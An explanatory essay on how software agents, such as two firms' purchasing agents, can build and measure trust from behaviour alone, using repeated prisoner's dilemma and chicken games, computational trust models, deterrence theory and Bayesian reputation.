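# Building trust between software agents from their behaviour alone

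## What does it mean to trust an agent you can judge only by its actions?

Trust between software agents is a topic in game theory and in the study of multi-agent systems, which are groups of programs that act independently and affect one another. It concerns how one program can come to depend on another, and how an observer could measure that dependence, when each program has only a record of the other's actions. The mathematics comes mostly from the theory of repeated games. The definitions of trust come chiefly from management research and computer science, and they differ on what would count as observing trust.

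Suppose two purchasing agents, one working for a pump maker and the other for a valve maker, swap surplus parts every Monday. Each agent picks a crate, vouches for its quality and ships it before the other firm's crate arrives, so each can send sound parts or pass off rejects as sound. Only the sound parts are worth anything to the sender. Neither firm shows the other its software, instructions or margins. The A2A (Agent2Agent) protocol, a standard for communication between AI agents, allows for this kind of secrecy. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* lists agents' ability to work together without revealing their memory, proprietary logic or tools as a privacy benefit. So when the pump maker's agent decides what to send this week, it has very little to go on except the crates it has already received.

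### The weekly swap as a repeated game

Game theorists would call a single Monday the stage game. Without seeing the other's choice, each agent either cooperates by shipping sound parts or defects by shipping rejects. It then receives one of four payoffs, which the literature labels with letters. An agent gets T (temptation) if it defects and the other cooperates, R (reward) if both cooperate, P (punishment) if both defect, and S (the sucker's payoff) if it cooperates and the other defects.

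The ranking of those four numbers determines the game. In a prisoner's dilemma the order from best to worst is T, R, P, S. With payoffs to the agent that chooses the row:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 1 | S = −4 |
| **Defect** | T = 4 | P = −1 |

Defecting scores 3 points more than cooperating whatever the partner does (4 instead of 1 if the partner cooperates, −1 instead of −4 if it defects), so an agent that considers only this Monday ships rejects. If both agents do this, each gets −1, when each could have had 1.

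In a chicken game, also known as hawk-dove or snowdrift, the bottom two payoffs trade places and the order becomes T, R, S, P:

| Chicken game | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 1 | S = −1 |
| **Defect** | T = 4 | P = −4 |

Perhaps two crates of rejects in the same week shut down both assembly lines, which is worse for either firm than accepting one bad crate. If its partner is about to defect, an agent now loses 1 by cooperating and 4 by defecting, so each agent gains if the other expects it to defect and therefore cooperates.

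The agents meet again next Monday, so they are in a repeated game, in which they play the same stage game round after round and can react to earlier moves. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, describe a strategy in such a game as a function from what an agent knows about its partner's past actions to its own next action. The strategy is fixed if its designer writes the function in advance and nothing revises it during play. Always defecting is a fixed strategy, and so is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

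Suppose the pump maker's agent plays tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, and the valve maker's agent always defects. Five weeks go like this:

| Round | Tit-for-tat's move | Defector's move | Payoff to tit-for-tat | Payoff to defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Defect | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | Defect | Defect | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | Defect | Defect | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | Defect | Defect | −1 | −1 |
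| 5 | Defect | Defect | −1 | −1 |
| Total | | | −8 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat loses the first round and never recovers the loss. The defector finishes ahead with a total of 0, but two tit-for-tat agents would have earned 5 each over the same five weeks. In the chicken game, the same ten moves would leave tit-for-tat at −17 and the defector at −12.

How much later rounds should matter depends on whether they will happen. If both agents knew which Monday was the last, each would have reason to defect on it. Nothing they did the Monday before could change that outcome, so they would have reason to defect then too, and so on back to the start. Perret and colleagues avoid this in the usual way, by assuming that after each round another follows with probability w, the continuation probability. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), which is 10 at w = 0.9 and 50 at w = 0.98.

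In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that always cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner earns 1 per round, for an expected total of 1/(1 − w). An agent that always defects earns 4 in the first round and −1 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 − w/(1 − w). The totals are equal at w = 0.6, when the game lasts an average of two and a half rounds. Above that, always cooperating earns more, but only because the partner reciprocates. The agent has to find out that it does.

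### Cooperation without trust

Tit-for-tat cooperated in round 1 and scored worse for it, but that doesn't show whether it trusted its partner. Cooperation is a move in the game. Trust is a willingness to depend on another agent's future moves while those moves could still do harm. Trustworthiness is the other agent's actual tendency to cooperate when it would gain more by defecting. Cooperation and trust can each occur without the other, though game theorists have often treated them as the same thing.

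Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, describe an employee who works smoothly with a colleague he does not trust, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm done. The employee appears to trust his colleague but is relying on the manager's protection. Purchasing agents could be in the same position if both firms traded through a marketplace that inspected crates and fined cheats. With a fine of 4 points, defecting in the prisoner's dilemma would yield 0 against a cooperator and −5 against a defector, while cooperating would yield 1 and −4. Any fine above 3 makes cooperating the better move whatever the other agent does. Both agents would then send sound parts every week, and after a year each would have a record of 52 cooperative moves. An observer could learn almost nothing from that record about what either would do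 if the marketplace closed. Mayer and colleagues similarly argue that strong controls in firms can hold trust back, because people may read good conduct as a response to the controls.

Predictability is not enough for trust either. An agent that always defects soon becomes entirely predictable, but no sensible partner would risk a crate of sound parts on it. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Employees can predict his reaction, so they keep bad news from him.

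Trust can also fail to produce cooperation. In the same model, a party acts only if its trust is greater than the risk it perceives. The pump maker's agent might rely on the valve maker's agent for a crate of washers but not for a crate of turbine shafts, even though it trusts that agent equally in both cases.

### What would count as evidence of trust

Mayer and colleagues define trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The truster expects the other party to do something that matters to the truster, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not it can monitor or control that party. They separate this willingness from acting on it, because the truster takes a risk only when it acts, for example by shipping a crate. They would therefore measure trust with a survey or something similar, and risk taking by what the truster does. Monitoring the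 other party would lower the risk-taking score, since it is a sign of avoiding risk.

This makes trust between two purchasing agents difficult to observe. The crates are visible evidence of risk taking, but an observer can infer trust from them only after ruling out fines and other safeguards. An agent that runs on a language model could fill in a questionnaire, but its answers would be useful only if they predicted its later actions.

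Mayer and colleagues also break trustworthiness down into ability, benevolence and integrity, and a record of moves gives better evidence of some of these than of others. A firm that keeps sending the wrong parts by mistake has a problem of ability. Integrity, which they define as adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable, shows in consistent past conduct, in reports from third parties and in the match between words and deeds. Benevolence, which means wanting to do good to the truster apart from any profit motive, is harder to judge, because a partner that sends sound crates for a year may wish the pump maker well or may only want next year's business. Defining trustworthiness as a tendency to cooperate when defecting would benefit the agent more in that round leaves the motive out. The original definition may not apply to simple software at all, since Mayer and colleagues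 reserve it for parties that the truster perceives as acting with volition, and it is not obvious that a two-line rule such as tit-for-tat qualifies.

A computer scientist can avoid the questionnaire by building the trust in. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, gave artificial agents a trust value to calculate with, a number from −1 up to but not including +1. At −1 the agent distrusts the other completely. Zero is different from distrust: the agent may never have met the other, or may have no view either way. Marsh left out +1 because it would mean blind trust, and an agent that trusts blindly has stopped considering the evidence. Each agent carries a basic disposition to trust, a general trust in each agent it knows, and a situational trust that it works out for the matter at hand:

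situational trust = utility of the situation × its importance × estimated general trust in the other agent

The agent cooperates if the result exceeds a threshold, which in Marsh's main version is:

cooperation threshold = perceived risk × importance ÷ (perceived competence of the other + estimated general trust)

An agent estimates general trust from remembered dealings in similar situations, and agents can differ in how they do this. Marsh's optimist takes the highest remembered value, the pessimist takes the lowest and the realist takes the mean. Suppose the pump maker's agent remembers values of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 from three earlier swaps, and that utility is 0.8, importance 0.5, risk 0.3 and competence 0.6. With the same partner and the same history, an optimist arrives at a situational trust of 0.36 against a threshold of 0.10, and a realist at 0.24 against 0.125, so both ship sound parts.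 A pessimist arrives at 0.08 against a threshold of about 0.19, so it does not.

Marsh acknowledges weaknesses in the arithmetic. Multiplying negative trust in a partner by the negative utility of a situation produces positive situational trust, which is odd behaviour to want from an agent. The values are subjective, so one agent's 0.5 may correspond to another's 0.7, and agents that shared their numbers could easily mislead one another. Still, the definition settles what trust is for the agent that holds it. That agent can read the evidence, a stored number, while the valve maker's agent can see only the crate.

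Perret and colleagues argue that definitions of trust based on inner states give no general way to measure it, because an observer may have no interpretable view of those states in a language-model agent, or even in a human. They also object to definitions that count cooperative choices as trust, because trust is only one of the causes of cooperation. They propose that an agent trusts its partner to the extent that it uses fewer resources to check what the partner did.

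These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same Monday. Suppose the pump maker's agent is Marsh's realist, with a trust value of 0.24 against a threshold of 0.125. It ships sound parts but also pays an inspector to open every incoming crate. By Marsh's definition, it trusts its partner enough to cooperate. Mayer and colleagues would say that the agent takes a risk by shipping and avoids some risk by inspecting, and they would want to ask about the willingness behind those actions. For Perret and colleagues, an agent that never stops checking has not begun to trust its partner, even if it keeps sending sound parts.

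### How much an agent can know about its partner

Agents that have no internal model of their partners can still differ in how much they know, and the possibilities form a rough scale.

In the most limited case, the agent sees only its own payoffs. If it ships sound parts and receives −4, it becomes less inclined to ship them again. It can learn this way without representing a partner at all. If it also has the payoff table, it can work out the partner's move, because an agent that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma receives −4 only if its partner defects.

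An agent with a record of its partner's moves can respond to them, as tit-for-tat does. The agent may have compiled the record itself or obtained it from third parties, and a third-party record may itself need checking. Perret and colleagues note that sorting genuine reviews of a seller from fake ones is slow, and that language models may make it slower by producing plausible fakes.

An agent can go further and hold beliefs about kinds of behaviour. Suppose it starts out thinking its partner is equally likely to play tit-for-tat or to always defect. Barring accidents, one crate is enough to tell which, because tit-for-tat never opens with a defection. If the partner might instead be playing tit-for-tat or always cooperating, the agent can't tell which while it keeps cooperating itself, because both rules then produce identical moves. It would have to defect once and watch the reply. These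 beliefs are still about behaviour, since a lookup table, a neural network and a clerk with a rulebook can all play tit-for-tat, and the agent need not know which of them it is facing.

An "internal model" is knowledge of the partner's code, goals or reasoning, which is at the top of the scale. The boundary is a little blurry, because a belief that the partner wants long-term business is partly a claim about its goals. But an agent that uses this belief only to predict the partner's moves, and drops it when those moves contradict it, is still judging the partner by its record of actions.

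It is hard for a firm to get access to the code or goals of another firm's agent, and commercial secrecy is the obvious obstacle. In the 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores AI developers on what they disclose, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earn no points on basic facts about their models, such as size and architecture. Agents add instructions, tools and memory to a model, and outsiders learn little about those either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 leading agents and finds that most developers share little about safety and evaluations. The researchers found no public information for 198 of the Agent Index's 1,350 fields, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. The gaps cluster under safety and under "Ecosystem Interaction", which a trading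 partner would presumably check early.

Two firms could show each other more under contract than they publish, but they may not have much to show. According to the AI Agent Index website, most of the agents run on a small set of closed-source models, and only the frontier laboratories and the Chinese developers run their own. The pump maker and the valve maker might both be renting the same model, with neither able to inspect its internals.

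Even complete disclosure might not help much, because a neural network is a very large collection of numbers, with no line that reads "ship rejects once the orders get big". The pump maker could run a copy of its partner's software to see what it does, but Perret and colleagues list this kind of simulation as a form of monitoring that can be very expensive.

An agent that can judge its partners only by their actions cannot distinguish between partners with identical records. Against a cooperative partner, a program that cooperates for twenty rounds and then always defects has the same record after round 20 as tit-for-tat. The agent also has little evidence to guide it when circumstances change in a way the record doesn't cover, such as an order ten times the usual size or a new version of the partner's software. When a bad crate arrives, it cannot tell a packing error from a decision to cheat.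 Readable code would help with all of these problems, but it would also remove much of the need for trust. Marsh remarks that if agents were transparent enough to show how much they trusted each other, trust would be of little use.

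## Why does a prisoner's dilemma call for trust and a chicken game for managing fear?

An agent that knows only its partner's past behaviour can reduce it to one number, q, the chance that the partner will cooperate in the next round. If the game is played only once, an agent in a prisoner's dilemma can ignore q, but an agent in a chicken game has to use it and does best by making the opposite move to the one it expects from its partner.

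With the pump maker's payoffs, cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma has an expected payoff of q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−4), or 5q − 4. Defecting has an expected payoff of 5q − 1, which is better by 3 at every value of q. In the chicken game, the expected payoffs are 2q − 1 for cooperating and 8q − 4 for defecting, so defecting is better when q is above one half and worse when q is below it.

| q | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate | Prisoner's dilemma: defect | Chicken: cooperate | Chicken: defect |
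|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

In *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues describe the prisoner's dilemma as a chance to show trust by cooperating or suspicion by defecting. This description fits a repeated game better than a single one. In a single round, an agent that is certain its partner will send sound parts still gains 3 by sending rejects, so it may defect without being suspicious.

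In chicken, an agent's record of cooperation gives the other agent a reason to exploit it. If the valve maker's agent estimates the pump maker's q at 0.9, it expects 3.2 from shipping rejects and only 0.8 from shipping sound parts. If the pump maker's agent has a record of stubbornness and a q of 0.1, the valve maker's agent loses less by yielding, and the stubborn agent collects 4. Littman and Stone observe in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* that a player in chicken has an incentive to act stupid, because an opponent that expects the player to defect no matter what will eventually back down. At a q of 0.5, neither move is better. If both agents then defect half the time, they shut down both assembly lines on one Monday in four and average 0 each, instead of the 1 each they would get by always shipping sound parts.

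### How much trust is enough

Beliefs about the partner start to matter once the prisoner's dilemma repeats. Suppose the pump maker's agent responds to the first bad crate by shipping rejects for as long as the swaps go on. A partner that cheats from the start gets the same total as a constant defector gets against tit-for-tat, so cheating stops being worthwhile at the same continuation probability, w = 0.6. For other payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P).

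This threat restrains only a partner that expects it and cares about future business, and the pump maker's agent doesn't know whether it has such a partner. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) considers a similar case with two strategies, Always Defect and Trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then retaliates. The chance of another round is 0.6. With single-round payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, two Trigger players total 7.5 each and two defectors total 5 each. When the strategies meet, the defector gets 7 and the Trigger player 4. Each strategy is therefore the best reply to itself, so the repeated game is a stag hunt. Cooperating is best if the other player cooperates, and defecting is safer if it may not. Skyrms concludes that repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without solving the problem of cooperation, because rational players still need "a measure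 of trust" to get the better outcome.

The measure can be worked out for the weekly swaps. At w = 0.9, an agent choosing between tit-for-tat and constant defection faces these expected totals:

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 10 | −13 |
| **Always defect** | −5 | −10 |

Let p be the chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat is worth 10p − 13(1 − p), and constant defection is worth −5p − 10(1 − p). Tit-for-tat is worth more when 18p is greater than 3, so the agent should choose it when p is above 1/6.

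That is a low bar. An agent that gives its partner a one-in-five chance of playing tit-for-tat thinks the partner will probably cheat, and it should still send sound parts on the first Monday. If it is wrong about the partner it loses 3 points compared with defecting, and if the partner does reciprocate it gains 15. The threshold for this pair of strategies is 3(1 − w)/2w, so it depends heavily on how long the swaps are likely to last:

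| Continuation probability | Expected rounds | Trust needed (chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 17% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 3% |

The firms can lower the threshold themselves. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) recommends breaking one large transaction into a series of smaller ones, so that each side can see whether the other has cooperated and loses little if it hasn't. Suppose the firms split each Monday's crate into five parts and swap one part every weekday, checking each delivery before sending the next. Dividing all the payoffs by five leaves the threshold unchanged, because their proportions stay the same. But the chance of reaching the next swap rises from 0.9 to about 0.979, which lowers the trust needed from 1/6 to roughly 1/31.

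An agent can use the 1/6 figure to decide how to play, but a firm would still have to decide whether to play at all. At exactly that level of trust, both strategies have an expected total of about −9.2, so a firm that could call off the swaps at no cost should do so. The calculation also covers only two strategies. A partner might reciprocate for months and then cheat, or it might cooperate on terms that favour itself. Suppose the valve maker's agent sends rejects every fourth week and sound parts in between, and answers any retaliation with permanent defection. The pump maker would average −0.25 a week by putting up with this, which is better than the −1 from mutual defection. *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* describes how such players can end up defecting forever because each made demands that the other would not accept. Stubbornness can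 therefore matter in a repeated prisoner's dilemma too, once the agents trust each other enough to cooperate but start to disagree about the terms.

### Why retaliation is hard to believe in chicken

In theory, permanent retaliation deters cheating just as well in chicken as in the prisoner's dilemma. A partner that believed the threat could get 4 by cheating once, but it would then yield and get −1 a week, because a crash would give it −4. A cheat gets the same payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, so in both games cheating stops being worthwhile at w = 0.6.

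The difficulty in chicken comes when the agent has to carry out its threat. Against a partner that always defects, at w = 0.9, permanent retaliation has an expected total of −40, while yielding every week has a total of −10. In the prisoner's dilemma the totals are reversed, with −10 for retaliating and −40 for continuing to send sound parts. Retaliating is therefore the better response to a committed cheat in the prisoner's dilemma, but in chicken the agent loses 3 more points a week by retaliating than by yielding. Its partner can work this out too and keep defecting.

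The economist Thomas Schelling drew this distinction for threats in general. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) argues that a threat to fight back if attacked is "no more than a communication of one's own incentives". Threatening to bump a car that doesn't yield the right of way is different, because the driver has no incentive to do it before or after the other car pulls out. Theorists of nuclear deterrence faced the same problem because, as *Perfect Deterrence Theory* notes, many of them used chicken to model two nuclear rivals. If conflict is the worst outcome for both rivals, it is hard to see why either would choose it.

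A short punishment is easier to believe. Suppose the valve maker's agent has been exploiting the pump maker's, which is considering one week of retaliation. If the retaliation works, both agents cooperate from then on, and if it fails, the pump maker's agent yields for good. At w = 0.9, retaliating loses 3 points more than yielding this week and gains 18 if it succeeds, so it is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 1/6. But if the valve maker's agent expects retaliation this week, backing down now gives it −1 followed by mutual cooperation, for a total of 8. Holding out gives it −4, followed by mutual cooperation if the pump maker's agent keeps fighting and by 4 a week if that agent yields. Holding out is better if the chance of yielding is above 1/9. Both agents can easily put their chances above these thresholds at the same time, and each loses 4 points for every week that they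 do.

In chicken, the victim of a defection can also punish the offender with less harm to itself. The offender could make amends by sending sound parts for two weeks while the victim sends rejects. The victim then earns 4 in each of those weeks instead of losing 4. The offender gained 3 by cheating, but it now gets −1 instead of 1 in each of the two weeks. At w = 0.9 this reduces its payoff by 3.42, so the cheating is unprofitable. An offender that expects its victim to defect does better by yielding than by causing a crash. This assumes that the offender accepts its role, and an agent that is trying to look stubborn won't.

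### Committing to a threat that nobody can read

Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, lists three ways to make a threat or promise credible: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk. Schelling's account of bargaining gives examples of the first two. A driver who speeds up until he can't stop can no longer yield, so the other driver must yield if he understands this. A man who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000 can make a legally binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. He would then rather walk away than pay $19,000, and the seller, who can see the bet, has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

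Both tactics work only if the other side can see the commitment. Otherwise, as Schelling points out, the buyer gives up flexibility for nothing. This is a problem for an agent whose partner cannot read its code. The pump maker could make about as firm a commitment as possible by shipping software that can only defect, but the valve maker's agent would learn of it only through a series of crashes.

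A stubborn agent may still gain by accepting some crashes. Suppose the valve maker's agent will yield for good after n crashes. At w = 0.9, the stubborn agent's expected total is 80 × 0.9ⁿ − 40, compared with 10 for mutual cooperation from the start. With four crashes it gets 12.5, which is more than it would get by cooperating, but with five it gets only 7.2. This calculation assumes that the partner learns and then gives in, whereas two stubborn agents would keep crashing.

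Schelling shows how easily that can happen even when commitments are clear. He imagines a society in which everyone treats an offer made with the words "cross my heart" as final. When two people bargain face to face, the first to speak wins. If they bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and then no sale is possible. Agents that choose their crates simultaneously every Monday face the same problem as the letter writers. Littman and Stone describe two clever opponents in chicken who each refuse to learn from the other for as long as possible, so that learning also becomes a contest of nerve.

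### Taking turns

In this chicken game, two agents do better by taking turns defecting than by always cooperating. If each defects one week and yields the next, each alternates between 4 and −1, an average of 1.5 a week, whereas each gets 1 a week from mutual cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, taking turns would give each agent 4 one week and −4 the next, an average of 0.

Alternation beats mutual cooperation only when T + S is greater than 2R, which is true of only some chicken games. In one that Littman and Stone use, T is 3.5, R is 3, S is 1.5 and P is 1. Taking turns there would average 2.5, so the agents would do better to cooperate every time. The order of turns also matters if the game may end soon. With the valve maker and the pump maker at w = 0.9, the agent that defects first expects a total of 16.3 and the other 13.7, both more than the 10 from mutual cooperation. If w were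 below 2/3, the agent that yielded first would prefer mutual cooperation, because the game might end before its turn to defect.

Unlike mutual cooperation in chicken, alternation doesn't require either agent to threaten the other to get through a given week. The agent whose turn it is to yield would get −4 instead of −1 by defecting, and the agent whose turn it is to defect would get 1 instead of 4 by cooperating. The agents do need some trust, because the one that yields this week sends sound parts, receives rejects, and depends on its partner to yield next week. If the partner keeps defecting, the agent must choose between a second loss and a crash.

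They also need a way to start alternating. Two copies of the same deterministic program would make identical moves every week and never take opposite roles. If each chose at random until their moves differed, they would spend an average of one week making the same move, at an average payoff of −1.5 to each, and could alternate after that. This is a small loss over ten weeks, though half of those matching weeks would be crashes.

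### Two things an agent might fear

Fear concerns different payoffs in the two games and leads to opposite moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent may defect because it fears being exploited. P is above S, so shipping rejects limits the damage if the partner does the same. In chicken, an agent may cooperate because it fears the crash. P is the worst payoff, so an agent that expects rejects protects itself by sending sound parts. Making an agent more afraid of its partner's next move would push it towards defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and towards yielding in chicken.

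Jervis, a political scientist who used these games to study relations between states, argues that the prisoner's dilemma gives players offensive as well as defensive incentives to defect. Subtracting payoffs separates the two. The offensive incentive is what an agent gains by defecting on a cooperator, and the defensive incentive is what it gains by defecting on a defector:

| | Offensive incentive | Defensive incentive |
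|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, one round | 3 | 3 |
| Chicken, one round | 3 | −3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma repeated at w = 0.9, constant defection compared with tit-for-tat | −15 | 3 |

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent has no reason to exploit a tit-for-tat partner, but it may still defect for fear of being exploited. Trust matters so much here because an agent that trusts its partner has no reason left to defect. In chicken, the only incentive to defect is to take advantage of a partner who will yield, so telling an agent that it has nothing to fear makes it more likely to defect.

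Jervis notes that heavy losses from war make cooperation more attractive, but if the losses grow until mutual defection is the worst outcome for both sides, the prisoner's dilemma turns into chicken. In the crates example, suppose a marketplace tries to encourage honest dealing by lowering P, the payoff for mutual defection, from −1 to −3. At w = 0.9, the trust needed for tit-for-tat drops from 1/6 to 1/34. If the marketplace lowers P further to −5, below the sucker's payoff of −4, each agent can start to benefit from a reputation for recklessness.

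### Reassurance and deterrence

An agent that wants its partner to cooperate can try to reassure the partner that it won't be exploited, which suits a partner that defects out of fear of exploitation. If the partner defects because it expects to get away with it, deterrence is more suitable, and the agent can try to show that it won't give way.

Jervis describes several ways a state can reassure another. It can make the other side less vulnerable, so that the other side loses less if it cooperates by mistake. Some American analysts argued around 1960 that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. A state can also increase what the other side gains from cooperation, or play down what it would gain by cheating. When Khrushchev offered to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, he stressed to Kennedy that Soviet leaders knew they could not successfully attack the United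 States, so Kennedy had no need to strike first.

Schelling's discussion of promises suggests a method two firms could use. A company benefits from its legal "right" to be sued, because without it nobody could safely lend the company money or sign a contract with it. Suppose the pump maker posts a bond that pays its partner 2 points whenever the partner sends sound parts and receives rejects. The partner's sucker's payoff improves from −4 to −2, and at w = 0.9 the trust the partner needs before playing tit-for-tat falls from 1/6 to 1/16. The pump maker's temptation to cheat also falls from 4 to 2. Such a promise works without anyone reading the pump maker's software, as long as somebody can verify what was in the crates.

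Jervis acknowledges that a partner can exploit reassurance. If it thinks the agent has little choice but to cooperate, it can threaten to defect unless it gets better terms. He cites de Gaulle, who won concessions by threatening to break up the Common Market, which his partners valued too much to lose. In chicken such threats are normal, and an agent would want to look ready for a crash. Schelling suggests dividing a large threat into small ones. Cutting off all foreign aid would hurt both governments so much that the recipient may not believe it will happen. A small cut for each small misuse of funds is believable, and a few early cuts make the later ones more so. The pump maker's agent could similarly spoil a tenth of a crate in response to a minor fault, instead of relying on the threat of a shutdown.

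*The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, an MIT course handout based on an earlier book by Jervis, describes what happens when a state picks the wrong policy. In the spiral model, a state punishes another to improve its behaviour. The other state becomes frightened or angry and acts more aggressively, so the first decides that its punishment was too mild. Two sides with only minor differences can end up at war this way. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions to improve the other's behaviour. The other state infers that threats work and makes further demands. When the first state finally stands firm, the other doesn't believe it and goes too far.

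Software can get into a spiral without feeling frightened or angry. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* defines a spiral as any self-reinforcing conflict process, and two agents that answer rejects with rejects fit that definition well enough.

Jervis gives historical cases of both mistakes. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told a Senate committee that a nation that claimed the NATO treaty was aimed at it was like the guilty man who flees when nobody is chasing him. Someone who reasons this way will read every defensive reaction as proof of aggression. The British made the opposite mistake with Hitler. They believed his grievances were limited and legitimate, and followed a policy that would have suited a Germany content with the existing order. These cases illustrate the models more than they test them, because historians know the outcomes and the governments at the time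 did not.

### Choosing when the partner's payoffs are hidden

The handout advises a state to ask whether the other side is an aggressor and sees itself as one, whether its claims are legitimate, how strong it is, and whether a concession would make it stronger. A purchasing agent could use some of this, but it most needs to know how its partner ranks mutual defection (P) and cooperating while the other defects (S). Jervis warns that coercion is likely to fail in the short run if the state cannot make mutual defection the other side's worst outcome, since the other side can refuse to cooperate. A valve maker with spare stock may be able to withstand a week of bad parts on both sides, and then its payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. One without spare stock has the payoffs of chicken, though both may be shipping rejects this Monday.

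Suppose the pump maker's own payoffs are those of chicken, w is 0.9, and its partner could be either type. The frightened partner has prisoner's dilemma payoffs. It defects this week and afterwards copies whatever the pump maker's agent did the week before. The exploiting partner has chicken payoffs. It defects until it has been through one crash, and then it cooperates for good. The pump maker's agent can expect these totals:

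| Policy | Frightened partner | Exploiting partner |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate every week | 8 | −10 |
| Defect until the partner cooperates, then cooperate | −40 | 7.7 |
| Cooperate for two weeks, then switch to the policy above if the second crate is also bad | 8 | 4.3 |

Constant reassurance scores 17.7 points less than deterrence against an exploiter. Constant deterrence scores 48 points less than reassurance with a frightened partner, because each agent waits for the other to cooperate first and neither does. The mixed policy avoids losses this large with either partner and has the highest expected total whenever the chance of a frightened partner is above about 7%.

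Sending sound parts for two weeks lets the agent learn something about its partner's payoffs from moves alone, because the two types respond differently. A frightened partner that receives a sound crate sends one back the following week, while an exploiter sends more rejects. If the partner is an exploiter, the agent loses about 2 points this way.

The test is easy to fool, since an exploiter that knew about it could send one good crate in the second week and go back to rejects in the third. As the deterrence model predicts, the exploiter might also take the two sound crates as evidence that the pump maker's agent will always yield, and so refuse to back down after the first crash. If it holds out for six crashes, the mixed policy totals −11.5, and the pump maker's agent would have done better to yield from the start.

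## How can past moves show that an agent is trustworthy?

A sound crate is evidence that a partner is trustworthy only if an untrustworthy partner might have sent a bad one. Suppose the pump maker's agent starts with a 10% belief that its partner is a reliable reciprocator, which never cheats a partner that cooperates, and a 90% belief that it is an opportunist, which imitates a reciprocator in each round with probability m. By Bayes' rule, after n sound crates in a row, the agent's belief that its partner is reliable is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × mⁿ).

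| Sound crates in a row | m = 0.5 | m = 0.8 | m = 0.95 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 78% | 25% | 13% | 10% |
| 10 | 99% | 51% | 16% | 10% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 91% | 24% | 10% |

Each sound crate multiplies the odds that the partner is reliable by 1/m, where m is the probability that an opportunist would also send a sound crate. If an opportunist would cheat one week in five, ten sound crates raise the odds about ninefold, which brings them to about even. If an opportunist would never cheat, even ten years of sound crates leave the odds unchanged. Heavy fines for cheating have the same effect because they lead opportunists to send sound crates too.

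Cooperation is therefore the strongest evidence of trustworthiness when an agent had the most to gain by defecting. Suppose an opportunist would send sound washers 95% of the time, because cheating on them gains little, but sound turbine shafts only 30% of the time. One good crate of shafts then raises the odds that a supplier is trustworthy about as much as 23 good crates of washers.

A bad crate lowers the belief that an agent is reliable. If reliable agents never made mistakes, a single bad crate would reduce that belief to zero. If any agent that means to send sound parts packs the wrong ones 5% of the time, and m is 0.8, a bad crate cancels out about seven good ones.

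All of this treats m as fixed, but an opportunist chooses it. If an opportunist knows its partner is keeping a record, it has a reason to behave well until it would gain more by betraying the partner than by keeping its record good.

### Cooperating until shortly before the end

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, worked out what a selfish agent would choose. Two players know how many rounds there will be, see each other's past moves and add up their payoffs without discounting. If each is certain that the other is selfish, both defect in every round, because they reason backward from the last one. Kreps and colleagues instead suppose that one player thinks there is a slight chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat.

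Let the pump maker's agent be the one with the doubt. If the valve maker's agent ever makes a move that tit-for-tat would not make, both agents know that it is selfish. The backward reasoning then applies again, and both defect for the rest of the contract. Until that happens, the argument goes like this:

1. The pump maker's agent can send sound parts until its partner first cheats, and rejects from then on. Compared with mutual defection, this costs it at most 3 points against a selfish partner and earns it 2 points a week against tit-for-tat. With belief q and n weeks left, it can count on at least 2qn − 3 points more than mutual defection would give.
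2. The valve maker's agent can secure almost as much by playing tit-for-tat, because a tit-for-tat player never finishes more than one cheated round (8 points here) behind its partner.
3. If the valve maker's agent cheats first, it gains at most 5 points over mutual defection that week and nothing afterwards.

The value of imitating tit-for-tat grows with the number of weeks left, but the gain from cheating first doesn't. So a selfish agent imitates tit-for-tat with certainty if enough weeks remain. With the pump maker's payoffs and a 10% belief, more than 112 weeks must remain, according to Kreps and colleagues' formula. In a five-year contract of 260 weeks, the valve maker's agent would imitate tit-for-tat for at least the first 148 weeks. In a fifty-year contract, it still wouldn't cheat before the last 112 weeks.

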